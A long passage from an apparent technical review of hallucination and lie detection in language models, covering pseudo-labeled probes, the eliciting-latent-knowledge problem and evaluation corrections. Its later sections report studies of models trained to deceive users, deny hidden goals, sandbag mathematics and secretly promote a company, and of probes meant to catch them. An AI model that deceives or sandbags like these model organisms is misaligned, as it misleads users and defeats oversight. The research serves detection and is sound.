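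The next table combines two of their experiments. For each dataset, it shows the share of selected pseudo-labels that were right and the final detector's AUROC. They used 64 labeled answers for TriviaQA.

| Pseudo-labeled answers added | TruthfulQA, labels right | TruthfulQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, labels right | TriviaQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.809 | – | 0.808 |
| Fewer than 64 | 100% | 0.835 | 100% | 0.783 |
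| 64 | 98.4% | 0.840 | 91.2% | 0.828 |
| 128 | 95.3% | 0.842 | 89.1% | 0.840 |
| More than 128 | 89.8% | 0.847 | 87.9% | 0.822 |
| Largest number tried | 81.8% | 0.842 | 87.0% | 0.810 |

Most of the performance comes from the labeled answers and the steering vector. Pseudo-labels add less than four points at best, and on TriviaQA nearly all of that gain disappears when the developer adds too many. Accurate pseudo-labels aren't enough either, since the detector did worse with the smallest TriviaQA selection, which had no errors, than with no pseudo-labels. This is probably because the most confident answers are also the easiest, so they add little new information and are unrepresentative of each class.

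Without the steering vector, the same procedure had an AUROC of 0.52 on TruthfulQA, and pseudo-labels did not improve it. Guessing labels helps only if the first round of training already separates the classes reasonably well.

### Class shares from a biased sample

Park and colleagues estimate the shares of truthful and hallucinated answers from the labeled answers, assuming these are a random sample. Suppose the 32 labeled answers came from complaints and a few spot checks instead, and half of them are hallucinated when the true rate is 20%. In the running example, optimal transport would then label about 5,000 answers as hallucinated, and at least 3,000 of those labels would be wrong even if the ranking were perfect.

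The confidence filter removes many of these errors. If the fixed shares put an answer with p = 0.3 in the hallucinated class, its mismatch is −log 0.3 = 1.2, compared with 0.05 for an answer with p = 0.95. The filter therefore drops it early. The filter removes fewer of these errors as the developer keeps more answers. The developer can also replace the sample's shares with a better estimate of π from a separate random check.

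Neither remedy works if the labeled hallucinations are the wrong kind. Suppose they are all obvious errors, and after the first round of training the detector gives subtle errors the same low scores as true answers. These low scores count as confident, so the subtle errors pass the filter with the label "truthful". With 8,000 truthful answers and 1,000 subtle errors in the example, about 11% of the confident "truthful" labels would be wrong, all of them on the errors the detector most needs to learn.

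### A second set of measurements

*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares its AUROCs with those Park and colleagues reported for the same model. The supervised classifier is SAPLMA, an older method that trains a small network on fully labeled hidden states.

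| Method | Tested by | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Park and colleagues | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| HaloScope | Yang and colleagues | 0.582 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| Steering vector | Park and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Steering vector | Yang and colleagues | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.702 |
| Supervised classifier | Park and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Supervised classifier | Yang and colleagues | 0.785 | 0.856 | 0.762 |

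In the first set of results, a steering vector with 64 labels beats a classifier with full labels on all three datasets. In the second, the classifier does clearly better on two of them. With Qwen3 8B, the classifier averaged 0.795 over four datasets, against 0.705 for the steering vector and 0.632 for HaloScope. Yang and colleagues were testing their own rival method. They may also have run HaloScope differently, because they list it among the methods trained on full labels, which doesn't match Du and colleagues' description. Both groups took their reference labels from an automatic similarity score, which is sometimes wrong. Still, a developer shouldn't count on guessed labels performing as well as real ones on new data.

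### The model's confidence as a label

A pseudo-label can also come from the language model's own confidence estimate. Srey and colleagues prompt Llama 3.1 8B to check a statement step by step and then give the probability that it is correct. They use this probability as the label, without rounding it to 0 or 1. The probe's input is the hidden state at the end of the checking text, rather than at the end of the statement. They also tried computing uncertainty from the token probabilities in the checking text, but the stated probabilities matched the truth better.

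This works better on subjects where the model is more accurate. On simple true and false statements, the probe's accuracy was 90.4%, less than a percentage point below the same probe trained on correct labels. On ChatGPT's answers to harder questions in fields such as medicine and finance, its accuracy was 70.6%, and the gap was six points. If the model has learned a common misconception as fact, its stated confidence will be high and the label will be wrong.

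Srey and colleagues found that the probe was more accurate than accepting every statement to which the model gave a probability above 0.5, even though the probe learned from the model's confidence. It did better at every model size, and the gain was largest, 12 points, for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Small models' hidden states evidently contain information about truth that their stated probabilities do not reflect.

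The model also wrote 16 statements it classed as true and 16 it classed as false. A probe trained on these 32 statements reached 86.3% on the simple statements. One published example of a false statement is that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was its motto for years.

For comparison, Srey and colleagues tested MIND, an earlier method whose labels have less to do with truth. MIND cuts off a Wikipedia article, has a language model continue it, and labels the continuation hallucinated if its names don't match those in the original text. For example, a true sentence about Marie Curie's Davy Medal is labeled hallucinated because the article went on to mention something else. The probe reached about 70% accuracy on held-out labels of this kind but only 52% on the simple true and false statements, because it had learned the labeling rule rather than truth. The test was somewhat unfair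 because MIND normally uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, but here it had to use another model's.

### Matching part of the pool to verified cases

PUAUDIT, Zhang and colleagues' method for auditing LLM judges, estimates which of a judge's unreviewed verdicts people would agree with. It represents each verdict by the difference between two responses' vectors. It first narrows the verdicts that people confirmed to the most typical 49% or so, then matches a share m of the unreviewed verdicts to these using partial optimal transport, which favors pairs whose difference vectors are close in direction. It reverses any unreviewed verdict whose matching score is less than half of the highest.

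The proof assumes that the vectors for correct verdicts all point in roughly the same direction and that those for wrong verdicts do not point close to it. The correct verdicts are then the closest matches, so the method matches them first. But it has to match the full share m. If 78% of the verdicts are correct and m is 0.90, at least 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong but still matched, however well the vectors separate the two kinds. For this reason, m must not exceed the true share of correct verdicts.

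However, the guarantee covers only the matched verdicts. If m is too low, PUAUDIT leaves many correct verdicts unmatched and reverses them. Zhang and colleagues varied m on programming questions where the judge agreed with people 78.1% of the time. At that rate, with perfect matching and m = 0.50, PUAUDIT would keep 50 correct verdicts out of every 100, fix about 22 wrong ones and reverse about 28 correct ones. The last column of the table follows from Zhang and colleagues' figures, since reversing a verdict is right only if the original was wrong.

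| Matched share m | Verdicts reversed | Agreement afterward | Reversals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 22.8% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 48.0% | 61.8% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 28.7% | 74.9% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 78.8% | 85% |

The best setting, 0.90, violates the proof's condition, while 0.70 satisfies it but makes the judge worse. Real vectors separate the verdicts imperfectly, so reversing only the few verdicts that match worst is safer. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set m to the judge's rate of agreement with people on held-out verdicts. That estimate is inaccurate if people choose which verdicts to review.

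The gains were larger when the judge was weaker at the start. For Mistral 7B, agreement rose from 58.4% to 67.9% on programming questions and from 53.0% to 66.7% on factual questions. For the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 78.0% to 80.0%. The largest improvement was on Mistral's miscellaneous questions, from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing all of the judge's original verdicts on those questions would have given 62.4%.

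The choice of model that produces the vectors matters even more. PUAUDIT's default, a reward model trained on human preferences, raised average agreement across four judges from 69.4% to 73.9%. When one general-purpose text model replaced it, PUAUDIT reversed every verdict and agreement fell to 30.6%.

All these figures measure agreement with human preferences. People may prefer a response because it is clearer or more complete, and both responses in a pair can be false, so PUAUDIT does not supply truth labels. A developer could try the same matching on verified true answers and treat the unmatched ones as hallucinated, but would have the same problem setting m. Single answers also have no rejected response to subtract.

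### When a student corrects its labeler

In several of these experiments, a probe trained on guesses did better than the guesses. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when this can happen. They call the source of the pseudo-labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. The usual theory of label noise doesn't apply, because a teacher gives the same input the same label every time, right or wrong. The teacher may also leave some inputs unlabeled, as a confidence filter does.

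Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse is true. The rule skips all other reviews. A student that sees only word counts can reproduce the rule by putting all its weight on those two words. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and learns nothing about the reviews the rule skipped. A linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which represent a review's meaning, can't isolate the two words so easily. To fit most of the labels, it has to learn something closer to sentiment.

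The theory makes this precise using neighbors, which for text could be paraphrases. A student is robust on an input if it gives the input's neighbors the same label. If a mislabeled answer has correctly labeled neighbors, a robust student can't copy the mistake without also getting the neighbors wrong, which would raise its training error. Lang and colleagues use a constant, here written E, to measure how common such neighbors are. It applies to any sizable group of correctly labeled inputs on which a student could be both right and robust. If E = 0.8 and such a group makes up half of the correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors include at least 40% of the mislabeled inputs.

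Take all inputs of one true class that received a pseudo-label. Let ρ be the share with the wrong label, D the share on which the student disagrees with its labels, and N the share on which it is not robust. Under some further conditions, the student's true error rate is at most

D + ρ(1 − 1.5E) + [2ρ / (1 − 2ρ)] · N

If N is close to zero, this is below the teacher's error rate ρ whenever D is less than 1.5Eρ. Lang and colleagues tested the two-word rule on film reviews with a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. The student's errors are the worst from five training runs.

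| True class | Teacher's error ρ | E | 1.5Eρ | Disagreement D | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 25% | 29% | 35% |

The condition holds for negative reviews, where the student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes, but fails for positive ones, where the student made slightly more mistakes than the teacher. Among reviews the rule had skipped, the student mislabeled 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

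A second bound covers skipped inputs, which must have both correctly and incorrectly labeled neighbors in roughly the right proportions. For a robust student with ρ = 0.10 and D = 0.10, this bound on its error is close to zero if E = 1, 12.5% if E = 0.5, and 50% if E = 0.2. Keeping only the most confident answers lowers ρ, but if the skipped answers have little in common with the kept ones, E is low and the student gains nothing on them.

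The theory suggests that scattered labeling mistakes are fairly harmless to truthfulness probes, but concentrated ones are not. If a teacher mislabels an occasional dosage error, similar errors with correct labels can still teach the student the right answer. If it mislabels nearly all of them, few correct examples remain, and the bounds don't apply to any group in which half or more of the labels are wrong. Truthful lists in the HaloScope example are such a group, and a student that reads the same hidden states can recognize lists and repeat the mistake.

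One possible remedy is to make the student more robust. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for a student that fits the pseudo-labels while treating neighbors as similarly as possible. A developer could rewrite some lists as prose and penalize the probe for scoring the two versions differently, which would discourage it from using format to fit the labels. Checking in advance whether correction will occur is harder, because measuring E requires knowing which pseudo-labels are wrong. A developer with enough verified answers to do that could test the student on them directly.

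*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on this theory by examining which training examples make correction possible. It distinguishes easy patterns, which the teacher can use, from hard ones, which only the student can use. Suppose a teacher recognizes invented citations but not wrong doses. It labels an answer containing both "hallucinated", and the student can learn from that answer what a wrong dose looks like in the hidden states. But it labels an answer with only a wrong dose "truthful", which trains the student to treat wrong doses as truthful.

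In Shin and colleagues' simulations, student models trained on enough examples containing both the easy and the hard pattern came close to the accuracy of training on correct labels. With very few such examples, they failed to learn the hard pattern and sometimes did worse even on easy cases. Guessed labels are therefore least likely to help a detector learn subtle hallucinations that rarely appear alongside obvious ones, so it makes sense for people to check those first.

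## When a probe learns something other than truth

Even many correct labels on randomly chosen outputs may not show what a probe trained on them detects. Suppose every false output that staff checked was about medicine and every true one was about films. A probe that detects medicine would then fit the labels as well as one that detects falsehood.

Let z be some other property of an output. If z = y for every checked output, the total loss for any w and b is the same whether the labels record z or y, so training produces the same probe. The PU risk, the noise corrections and the robust losses don't change this, because they too depend only on the labels and the scores. Checking more outputs of the same kind doesn't help either. A penalty on large weights favors properties that shift the hidden states a long way, whether or not they relate to truth.

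Near-agreement is almost as bad. If z matches the truth on 98% of outputs, a random sample of 500 contains only about 10 on which they differ, and a probe that follows z perfectly is 98% accurate. Several properties could play this role:

| Rival property | An output on which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| What a checker would believe | An invented court ruling that a reviewer accepts |
| What an LLM judge rewards | A correct answer that the judge rejects for hedging |
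| What the task asks the model to say | A false denial by a model told to protect a company |
| What the model itself endorses | A misconception that the model learned as fact |
| Topic or difficulty | A correct answer to a hard question |

### Topic, question type and negation

A detector can get a respectable score from topic alone. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 8,000 everyday answers and 1,000 of the 2,000 specialist answers are hallucinated. A detector that recognizes only whether a topic is specialist has an AUROC of 0.69, although it does no better than chance within each topic.

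*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three such shortcuts in benchmarks. Hallucination rates differ by subject, and for Llama 3 8B on one dataset they were close to 0% or 100% in many subjects. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Some answer keys are incomplete, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. The paper proposes taking the probe's score and subtracting the score that question information alone can achieve. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.76 in the example above, that would leave 0.07. The result is approximate, since the subtraction assumes that the contributions of question information and the probe's other information add up.

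A probe can also rely on a statement's wording instead of its truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that SAPLMA, the supervised classifier in the previous section's comparison, had learned something like "true and contains no negation". Its accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences.

### The human simulator

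A probe may learn what a checker would believe instead of what is true. This alternative is the hardest to rule out, because checkers supply the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor models the outcome of a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Its reporter takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

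Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator extracts the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same loss. If a thief later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

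Labeling mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose staff check all 10,000 answers in the running example and accept 200 subtle errors as true. A probe that tracks truth perfectly will mismatch 2% of the labels, so it will have a higher training loss than a probe that tracks what staff believe, which matches every label. More labels from the same staff push training further toward the wrong probe.

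Labeling cases that would fool an ordinary observer can rule out a reporter that imitates that observer, but not every reporter that fails to tell the truth. To create such cases, someone could tamper with the camera on purpose and record what really happened. A reporter that imitates the most careful possible observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still get these cases right and miss tricks that no person could understand. Christiano and colleagues then give the labelers AI assistance and find a similar counterexample.

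One proposed change to the training objective has the same problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, and they don't estimate how often such cases would arise. A linear probe is also far too simple to simulate a person, but a language model trained on human writing may well represent what people tend to believe, and then the probe only has to read that representation.

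### The model's own opinion

A probe can also learn whether the model would endorse its own answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one correct and one incorrect answer when both occurred, and asked the model whether each was right. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

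Lu used only correctness labels to train a probe, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. When trained on mathematics and tested on film trivia, or the reverse, the probe tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones. Its AUROC for correctness on these answers was between 0.126 and 0.433 in all eight tests, where chance is 0.5.

A small model explains how this happens. Suppose correctness moves the hidden state a distance a to one side or the other of the center, and the model's endorsement moves it a distance b in a perpendicular direction. A difference of averages between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones combines both directions. On the conflicting cases, wrong but endorsed answers then outscore correct but rejected ones by

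4(b² − a²)

The probe tracks whichever property moves the hidden state further. If endorsement moves it twice as far as correctness does, the probe's output matches the model's endorsement whenever the two conflict, apart from random variation.

Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and kept only confident self-judgements, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. But they do suggest that a probe is likely to miss hallucinations that the model is confident about.

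Two other studies raise similar doubts. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then tracked the unchanged probe's scores as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5 7B, the scores moved with whichever answer the model kept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists among its limitations that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

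### A game in which truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A game in Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the identification problem most clearly. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a fixed letter.

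Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes to read the secret bit from the hidden state just before the answer. These probes do not measure whether an answer is truthful. On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either. An ordinary benchmark has a similar ambiguity, because the true answer is also the answer the task calls for.

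The main test used a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals and did so on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs when predicting the secret bit on new rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three.

Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The labels allow a simpler reading. Because the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, training on either gives the same probe and the same scores. Let g₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and g₀ the score of one whose bit is 0. Then

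AUROC for truth = P(g₁ > g₀) + ½ · P(g₁ = g₀)

On rival trials the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the two groups trade places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(g₀ > g₁) + ½ · P(g₁ = g₀)

The scores for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1 because together they cover every possibility exactly once. A score of 0.006 for truth therefore means a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed this in 751 combinations of model and layer, but that only checks the software, since the relationship follows from the labels.

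The identity doesn't determine which property a probe follows. The table gives final-layer results for several models.

| Model | Rivals answered falsely | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, told to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
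| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward, different settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes followed the truth fairly well. Jayabahu looked for a simple rule for when a probe would reverse, but neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted reversal across all the models.

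The comparison between the two probes has several limits. The better probe was trained on labeled deceptive trials, but it also had 700 training examples instead of roughly 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The paper also doesn't report the better probe's scores on held-out ally trials. The answers are one token long and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt, which a developer looking for hallucinations would not have.

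To address the last point, Jayabahu had models infer the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model told to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the bit was stated instead, it was readable by layer 4. This difference is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived reliably when it had to infer the bit, and the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374 in a repeat of the experiment, so the main result has not been reproduced for inferred facts.

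The results also don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's hidden states along the better probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Validating a probe on the kind of output that staff have already checked can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 system prompts for a version of the game in which the model answers with the bit itself. A probe trained on ally trials under one prompt and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. When probes were refitted on ally trials under each prompt, their AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

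For one prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. A developer who had only ally trials could not have told which probe to use.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial with stated bits, and its score fell to 0.282 when applied to inferred bits, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A developer who retrains a detector after each model update should therefore run the old and new versions side by side. If their scores diverge, either the hidden states or the property the probe tracks may have changed.

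### Probes that generalized past their labels

A probe trained on ambiguous labels can still learn truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is too high by one.

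Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that the training labels are ambiguous in the same way as Jayabahu's, because on Alice's prompts the correct answer is also what the model will say. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The best method uses the hidden states for both possible answers, "true" and "false", side by side. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied by subject, and on science questions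 it recovered only 40%.

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Jayabahu's results fit this pattern, since the ally-trained probes that reversed at the final layer had scored 1.000 on rival trials at some earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues recommend finding how far the best layer's AUROC exceeds 0.5 on the kind of data used for training, then choosing the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of that margin. If the best layer scores 0.76, the rule selects the earliest layer that scores at least 0.747. Developers can apply this rule without labeled examples of deception.

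Another detector needs no examples of false output. It learns how the probes at all layers usually score Alice's easy questions and flags unusual patterns. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. However, an unusual pattern does not necessarily mean that the answer is false.

Bob's errors follow simple rules, and each model still had to give Alice correct answers, so computing the truth remained useful for its task. But a model that hallucinates because it never learned a fact has no correct answer for a probe to find.

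### Lies with verified beliefs

Tests of lie detectors need to establish what the model believes, since a model that sincerely holds a false belief isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 of their own. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To verify the beliefs, they discarded any response from their models if its written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. For some models, they also checked that the belief affected behavior on new tasks.

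The table shows median results for prompted lies and for these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
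| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes kept more of their ranking ability than their balanced accuracy suggests, so part of the failure comes from their alarm thresholds. An LLM judge that read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs, which gave the judge an advantage. They acknowledge that this is circular. Verifying a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method already catches.

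A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* on seven of these models and one of their own. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal but only one was lying, so no reader could have told them apart from the text. A probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

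Their training data show how to separate rival explanations. They used 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply:

| First answer | Reply | Label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Truthful |
| Honest | "No" | False |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | False |
| Deceptive | "No" | Truthful |

With equal numbers of each, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word in the reply predicts the label alone, so a probe has to combine the two.

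Other differences may also explain the improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues used larger probes that read many layers and tokens, and they kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning. The probes also weren't clearly better than a much simpler signal, which used the model's token probabilities to measure how strongly it leaned toward admitting the lie. That signal had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

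The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of that behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did not always believe it had the goal. Their own model secretly promotes a company to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, perhaps because the model doesn't have the goal when talking to them.

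All of these detectors look for statements that the model believes to be false. A truthfulness detector also has to catch false statements that the model believes to be true, which even a perfect lie detector would miss.

### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Even when the falsehoods are all deliberate, different training examples produce different detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on pairs of prompts, one telling a model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. Both prompts in a pair were followed by the same factual statement. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%.

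Researchers wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the standard prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick each probe. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice.

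The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions about known facts that put the model under pressure to lie. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. If so, the probe would again be tracking whether a reply matches the prescribed answer instead of whether it is true. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 but does not claim that aliasing caused it.

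Prompt pairs are also ambiguous because the label records the instruction, not what the model did. Jayabahu calculates how often the two agree in the game's rival trials. If the model lies in 5% of cases when told to be honest and in 80% when told to deceive, the label is right ½ × (0.95 + 0.80) = 87.5% of the time. Jayabahu also found that probes trained on such pairs could identify which instruction the model had received even when its response did not state the bit, so a high score doesn't show that they detect lies.

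Probes trained directly on part of each test dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The hidden states evidently contain enough information to separate the labels in those nine, although some of it may be specific to each dataset.

### Outputs worth labeling

A developer with a limited checking budget should spend some of it on outputs where truth and a rival property are likely to differ. How to find them depends on the rival:

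- For topic and difficulty, sample several answers to the same question and check a true one and a false one. Topic is then identical within each pair.
- For the model's own opinion, ask the model whether its answer is right, and check answers on which it disagrees with a judge that can search the web.
- For the prescribed answer, give the model roles that call for a false statement about facts that staff already know, and include cases where it tells the truth anyway.
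- For an LLM judge's preferences, check hedged but correct answers and fluent false ones.
- For what checkers believe, have one person write convincing falsehoods and record the truth, so that the labels don't depend on whether another person is fooled.

A first test needs only a small set of outputs, including both true outputs that the rival property marks as false and false outputs that it marks as true. The two labels are opposites on these outputs, so the AUROCs for truth and for the rival sum to one, as in Jayabahu's game. With 25 outputs of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08. An AUROC for truth of 0.8 would mean that the probe mostly follows the truth when the two conflict, and 0.2 would mean that it mostly follows the rival. To correct the probe, the developer can add more conflicting cases to the training data.

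Because the developer chooses these outputs on purpose, they can't be used to estimate π, and the developer should record their checking probabilities. The test also covers only rivals that someone has thought of. If a falsehood would deceive every available checker, even one with expert help and AI assistance, nobody can supply the label needed to distinguish truth from what people believe.

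## Measuring a detector and setting its alarm threshold

Incomplete test labels make scores misleading even for a detector that tracks truth. In the running example of 10,000 answers, a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 5% of truthful ones would flag 1,600 of the 2,000 hallucinated answers and 400 of the 8,000 truthful ones. But the developer has labels for only 500 confirmed hallucinations.

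### Correcting the false-positive rate and AUROC

Under SCAR, the detector flags about 400 of the 500 confirmed cases, so the developer measures the catch rate correctly. Among the 9,500 unchecked answers, it flags 1,200 hallucinated and 400 truthful ones. A developer who treats every unchecked answer as truthful counts all 1,600 flags as false alarms and calculates a false-positive rate of 16.8%, although three quarters of the flagged answers are hallucinated.

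The correction needs the share of unchecked outputs that are hallucinated, α, which is 0.158 here. Write γ for the catch rate, η for the true false-positive rate and η_U for the share of unchecked outputs that the detector flags. Then

η_U = α · γ + (1 − α) · η

and solving for η gives

η = (η_U − α · γ) / (1 − α) = (0.168 − 0.158 × 0.80) / 0.842 = 0.05

Counting unchecked outputs as truthful also turns AUROC into the proxy described earlier, A_U = α/2 + (1 − α) · A, which is about 0.84 when the true AUROC A is 0.90. The correction is

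A = (A_U − α/2) / (1 − α)

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive both formulas and extend them to confirmed cases that include some truthful outputs. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a more general version for AUROC. If a share a of the outputs labeled hallucinated are truthful, and a share b of those labeled truthful are hallucinated, then

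apparent AUROC = (1 − a − b) · A + (a + b)/2

For the judge that misses 20% of hallucinated answers and flags 5% of truthful ones, a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.80 against the judge's labels. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, changes in the same linear way, so the threshold that minimizes it on the flawed labels also minimizes it on correct labels. They give strong evidence that other common measures, such as accuracy, lack this property in general.

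A wrong estimate of π makes these corrections inaccurate. If the developer estimates π at 0.28, α becomes 0.24. The corrected false-positive rate is then −3%, which is clearly impossible, but the corrected AUROC is 0.94, which looks plausible.

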